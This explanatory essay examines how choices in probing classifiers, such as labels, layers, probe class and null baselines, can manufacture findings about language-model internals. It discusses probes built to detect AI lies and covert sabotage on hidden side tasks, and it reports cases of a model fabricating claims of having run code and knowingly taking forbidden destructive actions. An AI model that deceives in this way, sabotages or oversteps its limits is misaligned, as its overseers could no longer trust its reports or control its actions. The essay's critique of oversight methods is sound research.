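# How assumptions built into probes can manufacture findings about model internals

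## What is a probe, and what does it take for granted?

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property from a neural network's internal activity. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 experiments in language processing that tried to recover grammatical and semantic properties of words from their numerical representations. AI safety researchers have since used probes on large language models to look for properties that are harder to define, such as whether a model believes what it asserts, has a goal it does not mention, or has noticed that it is being tested.

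A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Researchers use probes because the numbers are unlabeled and people learn very little by looking at them directly.

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on a collection of texts and saves the activations from some layer and position. Each text gets a label, for example 1 if the assistant lies in it and 0 if it does not. The researcher then fits a classifier on some of the texts (the training set) to predict labels from activations, and tries it on the rest (the test set). The two sets must be separate because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples, so a good score on those would not show that it works on new texts.

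The simplest common form is the linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is close to the labels. Usually many choices do this equally well. If each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 500 training examples, infinitely many choices of w classify every example correctly, provided no activation is an exact linear combination of the others.

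Regularisation is anything that makes the fitting procedure favour some of these solutions over the rest. A common version adds a penalty, λ‖w‖², which grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, here over possible weights, that a researcher holds before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior distribution, p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w). A penalty on large weights acts as a prior in favour of small ones, whether or not the researcher thinks of it that way.

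Most of the relevant studies evaluate their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

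### Eight choices in one study

Belinkov writes the result of a probing experiment as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where f is the network, D_O its training data, g the probe and D_P the labelled texts. The score depends on the network and training data under study, but also on the probe and labelled texts, which the researcher supplies. In practice, the researcher has to make eight choices that the data leave open: the definition of the property, the labels, the prompts, the layer and token position, the probe class (the set of functions the probe can be chosen from), the regularisation, the metric and the baseline. A specification is one complete set of these choices.

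*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of a study that trained probes to detect lies and sabotage by language models. The work is careful and the results are strong, but it has open choices, as any probing study does.

Hollinsworth and colleagues first define what they are looking for. "Deception" usually involves an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish in a machine, so they instead look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. The difficulty is then deciding what a model believes. They count a model as believing a statement if any one of three conditions holds: the context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool; the model asserts it once the researchers remove some pressure to deny it; or the model does well on training data that it could not have mastered without learning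 it. Oddly, a knowing falsehood can therefore be true, if the context misled the model. It can also deceive nobody, as when a user's own message tells the model to lie. A researcher who cared about intent would not label that answer deceptive.

The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, and the researchers apply their definition to each one using evidence inside the transcript. The labels can therefore be reused for any network, but they rest on the assumption, made for each transcript, that a competent model believes what its context plainly shows. The researchers estimate the label error at 0.74%, treating the judgments of another model, Claude Fable 5, as the truth. Since that model worked from a similar definition, the figure is good evidence that the researchers applied their definition consistently, but not that the definition captures belief.

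About three quarters of the transcripts start from existing datasets, to which the researchers appended a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no reply. Other models or people wrote nearly all of the text, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning. To test the probes on agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues used SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of simulated jobs in which the agent is sometimes instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each step they inserted a question and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". They tried three wordings. On SHADE-Arena they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. On BashArena they asked directly about a hidden side task, because less specific questions produced false alarms in long episodes. The more specific question was a sensible choice, but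 it ties the result to a wording that suited the test.

Researchers also have to choose where in the network to look. The study takes activations from six layers, evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through, at the tokens of the final exchange. The simpler probes use only the last token. For these, the researchers fit one probe per layer and average across the layers whose training loss, a measure of error, is below 0.6. Many other choices of layers, tokens and loss cutoff would also be reasonable.

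Hollinsworth and colleagues compare four classes of probe. The first is linear, and the second is a two-layer network with 256 hidden units. The third compresses activations from several layers and classifies them by their average and by how they vary together across tokens. The fourth, which they call the axial probe, is a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) that combines information across both tokens and layers. They describe it as the probe with the fewest built-in assumptions about how a network represents concepts. But fewer assumptions also give a probe more room to compute the answer itself.

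Most papers give regularisation less attention than anything else on the list. Here the researchers searched a grid of training settings and checked that the best ones also worked well across models. Such a search normally selects for predictive accuracy. If two settings produce probes that predict equally well but find different directions in the activations, the search gives no reason to think that the network itself uses either direction.

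The headline result is an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. AUROC summarizes performance across every possible alarm threshold, which can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. In another of the study's tests, two models deny having the same hidden goal, and only one of them is lying. The axial probe reaches an AUROC of 99.5% on this test, and at a fixed threshold it catches 94% of the lies and flags 3% of the honest denials. If one denial in a thousand were a lie, the probe would raise about 32 false alarms at that threshold for every lie it caught.

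A probe's score has to be judged against a baseline. Belinkov illustrates this with an invented score of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. Researchers have compared such scores with always guessing the most common label, with probes on simpler word representations, with probes on randomly initialised networks, and, at the upper end, with human performance. Hollinsworth and colleagues used language models that monitor the agent's text, the best of which scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The probes score higher by a point or less, and the comparison is not quite even. An agent on a side task has the hidden instruction in its context, so its activations may carry traces of it, while the text monitors receive neither the system prompt nor the agent's reasoning. Such traces cannot fully explain the probes' performance, because the researchers count the steps before the sabotage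 begins as negative cases, and a probe that detected only the instruction would flag those too. Still, the comparison with text monitors shows whether probes are worth deploying, not what they detect.

### Decodable, represented, used

People draw three conclusions from a good probe score. The weakest is that the property is decodable, meaning some probe in the class can predict it from activations on held-out cases. A stronger one is that the network represents the property, meaning the network itself has computed something that tracks it. The strongest is that the network uses the property, so changing that representation would change the network's behavior.

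Information can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network hasn't computed it or doesn't use it. When a network has just read an addition problem, its early activations carry the two numbers, and a powerful enough probe could add them itself, so the sum would be decodable before the network had computed it. A probe can also succeed by tracking something correlated with its target, such as length, if the lies in a dataset tend to be longer than the honest answers. (FIBS controls for length.) And a network may compute something that its later layers don't use. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property from networks whose training task didn't require it.

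In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept "P is encoded" as a conclusion from probing but reject "the model uses P". They also reject the inference from a low score to absence, since the probe may just be too weak. Accepting "P is encoded" is somewhat generous to probes, because the same survey warns that success with a complex probe may show only that a property is computable from the activations, which is a weaker claim. Papers often move from the weaker claim to the stronger one. For example, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that "evaluation awareness is internally represented and can be extracted through linear probes". A successful linear probe directly supports the claim about extraction, but the claim about representation first requires ruling out that the probe is detecting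 something merely correlated with evaluation awareness.

Evidence of use requires an intervention. One method deletes the probe's direction from the activation,

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and then checks whether the network's behaviour changes. The record is mixed. Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties in this way, properties that probes recovered well were not always ones whose removal did much harm to the network's predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues instead adjusted activations with the help of a probe for subject–verb agreement, and the network got better at sentences designed to test agreement. Their property, at least, was in use. A null result is harder to interpret, because as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information in a second place. Belinkov's own advice is to match the check to the claim: measure the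 probe's complexity if the question is how easily a property can be extracted, and intervene if the question is whether the network uses it. Even with good controls, Belinkov thinks probes support relative claims better than absolute ones about the quality of a representation.

Decodability is enough for some purposes. A detector can be useful without explaining what it detects, and Barez and colleagues defend probes as detectors on much the same ground. But they list "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" as an inappropriate use, and AI companies now do something close to that.

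Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, includes readings of the model's internals in its alignment assessment. The stated reason is that a sufficiently clever model might hide its intentions from behavioural tests. The tool, a natural language autoencoder, is related to the probe, but it turns an activation into a written description instead of classifying it. In one case, an early version of the model could not run code but reported that a new game strategy won "in my runs". The descriptions of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was aware of the fabrication. The phrase may instead reflect the conversation, which also made it evident that the tools were missing. Barez and colleagues report that existing tools of this type often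 reconstruct the input text and infer an explanation from it. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated a significant misalignment concern.

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used what it called "white-box probing techniques". Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, on one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. It used contrasting pairs of examples to match features to concepts, such as deception and distress, from a list drawn up mostly in advance. It then flagged transcripts for human review if a feature's peak activation was in the 99th percentile of a reference set. With a different list, layer or cut-off, the reviewers would have received different transcripts.

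Anthropic also added feature directions to the model's activations and observed how its behavior changed. Features that its researchers had linked to rule-breaking made destructive actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where they seemed to prompt caution or refusal. Two months later, the summary of the Claude Mythos 5 assessment stated that, according to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them", which is a claim about what the model believes. If the analyses detected only that the text concerned something forbidden, the model may not be breaking rules knowingly, and that problem calls for a different remedy than knowing rule-breaking does.

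## Can a probe find a property in a network that has learned nothing?

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The usual analysis of such a scan divides the head into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one for a change in signal while the photographs are showing. Of the 8,064 voxels tested, 16 passed a common threshold, p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. About one voxel in a thousand passes that threshold by chance, so noise alone should produce about eight. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed.

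The salmon is a useful subject because nobody doubts the right answer. Null models serve the same purpose in the study of neural networks. A null model is a system that certainly lacks the property, and researchers run the same analysis on it to see what they find. They usually use a randomly initialised network, which has the architecture of a trained network but random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model. The researchers randomised its weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several directions in these activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

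The correlations, like the salmon result, come from running many tests, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. Probe accuracy can also have a cause that this correction doesn't address. Even a random network gives each word its own vector and passes most differences between its inputs on to later layers. A sentence containing "awful" therefore produces different activations from one containing "great", and the probe can learn from the labels which differences predict sentiment. In that case the activations do contain information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned it.

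### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons* proposes a simple test. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and on B null networks, then computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the real network's score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the other B scores. It would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1).

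With B = 20 null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, about 0.048. The real network must score higher than all 20 to pass the usual 0.05 threshold, because a single null score as high as the real one raises p to 2/21, about 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest p is 1/101, about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four null networks score as high as the real one (5/101). The test is valid for any B, but a larger B allows smaller p-values and makes the test better able to detect a real difference.

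Testing many layers can produce false positives, as testing many voxels did in the salmon study. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by BERT's 12 layers gives about 0.0042. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the researcher would need at least 239. An option that needs fewer networks is to take the best layer's score from the real network and from each random one, and run a single test on those scores.

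*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, with B = 100 each time. For sentiment, the researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 IMDb sentences. Probes on every layer of the pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so training may have contributed something that this experiment was too small to establish.

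The second task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 500 sentences. The pretrained network did best in its middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Its advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than its advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names, which Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier done to look for signs of a "world model". *The Dead Salmons* repeats one of their experiments on Pythia-160m, a small open model. Its null networks had random layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The paper scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average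 location. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The trained layers raised this slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the end of the network. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the null networks.

That last figure is large mostly because the random networks differ so little from one another, but the increase in R² is modest. The embeddings are a product of training, so the 0.45 reflects something the model learned too. The token embeddings alone, with no further computation, already contain much of the geography that a probe can find.

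### Memorised words and control tasks

Researchers knew well before this that untrained networks could produce strong probe scores. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers. Its probes had 1,000 hidden units and predicted parts of speech and a set of 1,327 finer tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on the finer tags.

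When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the data, those on the untrained network scored below those on every trained network, and below a baseline that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that, with enough examples, the probes were identifying neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single activation, and these did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. Training seems to discard some detail about exact words that a probe with plenty of data can use.

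Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to measure memorisation directly. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. English grammar does not help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

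On the first layer of ELMo, a language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes would have seemed equally good on the real task alone. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

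Their argument assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption by running a control task on both a pretrained GPT-2 and a randomised copy. They used two ordinary probes and a method of their own. Instead of training a separate classifier, their method learns a string of artificial tokens that prompt the model itself to give the tag. Accuracies are in percent.

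| Method | Real tags, pretrained | Random tags, pretrained | Real tags, randomised | Random tags, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two-layer probe scored 69.6% on the random tags using the pretrained network's activations, but only 45.7% using the untrained network's, so the probe's capacity isn't all that matters. The pretrained activations evidently make it easier to recognise words and therefore to memorise a tag for each. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the representation as well as an overpowered probe.

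The two controls also rank the methods differently. Prompting comes last by selectivity, with a gap of 19.8 points between real and random tags, but first by performance on the randomised network, because its 13.1% is barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). Li and colleagues trust the second comparison, but it favours their method. Prompting needs a working model to respond to the prompt, so randomising the weights disables the method as well as removing whatever the model had learned. Selectivity remains useful as a rough measure of how much a probe achieves beyond looking up words, though it does not cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the network's.

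### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The need for labels does not fully explain the trouble with probes, because similar results turn up with sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Anthropic used to break Claude Mythos Preview's activations into features, learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. People cannot inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from passages that activate it. They then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active.

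Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. Descriptions of features from the trained networks scored higher in the smallest models, but the scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest. The scores fell almost to chance when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. So a network with random weights can produce features that are easy to describe, provided that each token enters it in a consistent form.

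In the random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, while in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe, which is presumably why it scores so well. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained networks, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more there. They also mention earlier work on chess models, in which autoencoders did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. Language may be unusually prone to this problem because single words carry so much meaning.

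In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also got high description scores from a random GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. For a trained GPT-2, the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of 95 further runs. Reappearance is a good additional check, though a feature can fail it without being spurious. They found that the unstable features in trained networks still occupied much the same region of activation space from run to run, but each run divided that region differently.

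Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. One of these baselines could still learn a good deal, which makes the similar scores weaker evidence against trained autoencoders. Its directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that allows a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. The stronger evidence comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, where three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features even though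 they explained about 71% of the variance.

### What does each null model rule out?

These experiments change different things, and beating one null model says little about another. The table compares the main options for a probe.

| Null model | What the researcher randomises | Explanation that a better real score rules out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The match between examples and labels | Chance, or a bias toward common labels | Whether the network learned anything |
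| Control task | One label per word | Memorising arbitrary labels for words | How much the representation helped with memorising |
| Full reinitialisation | All weights | The input and architecture are enough | Whether training produced the property or something correlated with it |
| Reinitialised layers, original embeddings | Weights after the embeddings | The embeddings are enough | Which layers did the work |
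| Reinitialised single block | Weights of one block of layers | That block's learned weights make no difference | Whether the block computes the property or later layers merely need its output |
| Random rotation | The axes of the activation space | Any choice of axes would do as well | Whether a linear probe's finding is learned |

Shuffled labels are the most common control, and people easily read too much into them. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to its activations on one of them. They then trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activation at the final token alone. On the untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels, which is about chance for nine sentences. The probe easily beat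 the shuffled-label control even though the network had learned nothing, because the randomly weighted attention layers carried traces of the added vector to later tokens. After a short period of network training, the probe reached 98.3%, and only the comparison with the untrained network shows how much of that accuracy came from training. At that stage, the model's own answers about which sentence had been altered were still at chance.

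Researchers also can't safely assume what a shuffled-label probe will score. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted lists of human-rated properties of words from BERT's embeddings. On one dataset they scored 0.25 with the real properties, 0.10 with shuffled ones and 0.01 with random noise. The shuffled lists kept the overall pattern of common and rare properties, which lifted the score well above zero. Across three datasets, the real scores were about two and a half to three times as high as the shuffled ones, so Abdelhalim and colleagues overstate the similarity when they describe them as nearly the same. But a researcher who took zero as the baseline would still have given the embeddings too much credit.

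Some recent studies handle this well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it is significantly better than a shuffled-label probe and at least 5% better on average. The second condition matters because a tiny difference becomes significant with enough repetitions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes for categories of words, compares each category with random sets of tokens that match it in frequency, length and several other respects. This tests for specific shortcuts that shuffling the labels would miss. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, points out that one of its standard controls must score exactly 0.500 because the activation is identical for every version of an item. That control can confirm that the code works but isn't evidence for the finding.

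Random rotation has the reverse problem when researchers apply it to saved activations. It multiplies every activation h by the same random orthogonal matrix Q, which turns the whole cloud of points without changing any distance or angle. For a linear probe with weights w,

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h and ‖Qw‖ = ‖w‖

so the rotated probe makes the same predictions and pays the same penalty for large weights. Apart from rounding and optimisation error, every null score equals the real score, and the test gives p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1 whatever the network has learned. Rotation makes sense for claims about particular axes, for example that a single neuron stands for sentiment, or for probes with a penalty that favours using only a few neurons.

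### When a finding does not beat the null

A probe that does no better on a trained network than on a random one may still be reading real information, because this comparison measures what the trained network adds. *The Dead Salmons* makes this point about its own part-of-speech result. Much of the part-of-speech information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the layers that failed the comparison still contain it.

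Even that increment depends on the probe. A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about a text's label than the text does. Training can only make the information easier to extract, and how much this helps depends on how hard the extraction would otherwise be. Zhang and Bowman compared the same networks on the same tags with two amounts of probe training data, and the trained network's lead was small when the probe had plenty of examples and large when it had few. A researcher who had tried only the larger dataset might have concluded that training contributed very little.

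For the same reason, a random network is a harder baseline to beat when individual words reveal the property than when the property takes several steps to work out. If a lie detector did equally well on a real model and a randomised copy, the most likely explanation would be that the wording of the transcripts reveals the lies. The real model might still represent the difference between a lie and an honest mistake, but researchers would need transcripts with less revealing wording to find out.

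## How does the choice of probe class change the finding?

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each equal to +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The property of interest is present when the coordinates have the same sign. A researcher fits a linear probe, p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b), by minimising logistic loss.

h₁ averages zero among the positive cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also among the negative cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The same is true of h₂. So when both weights are zero, no small change to them reduces the loss. Because the logistic loss is convex, no larger change reduces it either, and the best linear probe has zero weights. That probe gives every activation a probability of 0.5, so its AUROC is 0.5, and more data won't help.

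If the researcher also gives the probe the product h₁h₂ as an input, a positive weight on the product alone is enough to classify every example correctly, because the product is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. A two-layer network doesn't need the extra input. With four hidden units, it can compute |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|, which is 2 when the signs match and −2 when they differ. A researcher who used a linear probe on h₁ and h₂ alone would report that the property is missing, while one who used either of these other probes would report that it is perfectly decodable from the same activations.

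### Othello

A much-studied network has the same structure as this artificial example. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "A4", with no boards or rules. After training on 20 million synthetic games, the network ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time.

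Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the network represented the board. Linear probes did badly, only slightly better than on a random network. Two-layer probes did very well, and the researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network with different labels, classifying each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe was almost always right.

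| Probe | Labels | Network | Lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Random | 26.7% (Li and colleagues) |
| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | Random | 25.4% (Li and colleagues) |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 20.4% (Li and colleagues), 25.0% (Nanda and colleagues) |
| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | Trained | 1.7% (Li and colleagues), 1.3% (Nanda and colleagues) |
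| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Trained | 0.4% (Nanda and colleagues) |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between labelling a disc by colour and labelling it by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even if it can read both m and t, while a two-layer probe can combine them to get the colour.

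The linear probes' error rate fits this explanation. About 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that identified the occupied squares but assigned their colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels, because the rules are the same for both players and a legal move depends on whose discs are where, not on their colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes the same argument and reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer version of the network.

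Both teams also showed that the network uses what their probes found. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours". They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors with the nonlinear method and 0.10 with the linear one, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. So Li and colleagues were right that the network tracks the board, but the conclusion about the form of the representation changed, and that conclusion depended on the labels as much as on the network.

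Nanda and colleagues call the danger "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

The same thing could happen with lies. A model that answers yes-or-no questions might represent, separately and linearly, whether the correct answer is "yes" and whether it is about to say "yes". Its answer is wrong exactly when the two differ. If the four combinations were equally common, a linear probe for wrong answers would find nothing, even though the model represents both facts needed to detect them. The two-layer probe can succeed in such cases, where the researcher's labels don't match the network's own variables. Researchers have also compared linear and nonlinear probes on an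 agent that moves around a grid.

### Should a probe be simple or accurate?

A probe that can combine variables itself can also do work that the network has not done. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. They tested this on grammatical dependencies, where the probe has to find the word that each word attaches to. A relatively simple probe scored 89.0% and a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. When they instead gave each word an arbitrary attachment rule, the simple probe scored 82.4% and the more flexible one scored 93.0%. The more flexible probe was better at memorising arbitrary rules than at the real task, so its extra 3.3 points on the real task may not reflect anything about the network.

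Another reason to prefer simple probes is that later layers also have to read the activations, and they start by multiplying them by matrices. If a linear probe can find a property, a single neuron in the next layer probably can too. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this may be why linear representations emerge. A simple probe can also be nonlinear. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, while selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, rose from 4.5 to 16.6.

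Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring how much an activation R reduces uncertainty about a label T. Information theory has a standard measure of this, mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains for an ideal observer who has seen the activation. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly. But the average logarithmic loss of any probe q, written H_q(T | R), is at least as large, so

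I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe therefore underestimates the information in the activations, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size, and it makes no sense to worry that the probe has "learned the task", because learning the task from the activations is how a probe measures the information in them. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises probes that memorise well, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

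Their argument has an odd consequence. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that for any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A network's activations R are a function of its input S, so they cannot contain more information about a property T than the input does, and I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). If different texts always produce different activations, the activations also determine the text, and the two quantities are equal. An ideal lie detector would then do exactly as well on the transcript as on the model's activations, or on those of a random network that kept its inputs distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the network.

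Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 probes each time. BERT's activation for a word should determine which word it is, so BERT cannot contain less information than fastText. Yet for parts of speech, the estimated gain from using BERT was negative in six languages, and as low as −4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish. For dependency labels, the gain was positive in every language but never more than about 12%. They attribute the impossible negative values to the difficulty of learning from limited data. Even their best probes were therefore partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

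Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. They showed that it is valid in information-theoretic terms. They also found that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the baselines of Pimentel and colleagues mostly favour the same probes.

The disagreement is largely about what a probe is for. For detection, the most accurate probe is best, provided it works on new cases. But a very flexible probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what the model itself represents.

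### Measuring ease of extraction

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the probe class. Let V be the set of probes allowed. The remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

The usable information is the reduction in loss compared with the best prediction made without X:

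I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If the probe class V contains every possible function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. In the same-sign example, the label has one bit of uncertainty. The best linear probe does not reduce it, so the usable information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for a class that includes the product h₁h₂. If the network's next layer calculated h₁h₂ and stored it as a coordinate, the information usable by a linear probe would rise to 1 bit, although the mutual information would stay the same.

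Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not apply to it. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. With unlimited computing power, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Once V is restricted, it makes sense again to ask whether a layer has made information available that was not readily available in the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), for example, uses the measure to compare representations.

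Reporting usable information makes the choice of probe class V part of the result, though researchers must still decide which probes belong in V. A result of "0 bits for a linear probe" is harder to misread than "not represented".

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the probe be complex but charge for the complexity. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her compress the labels, but Bob needs the probe too. The total cost is

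description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

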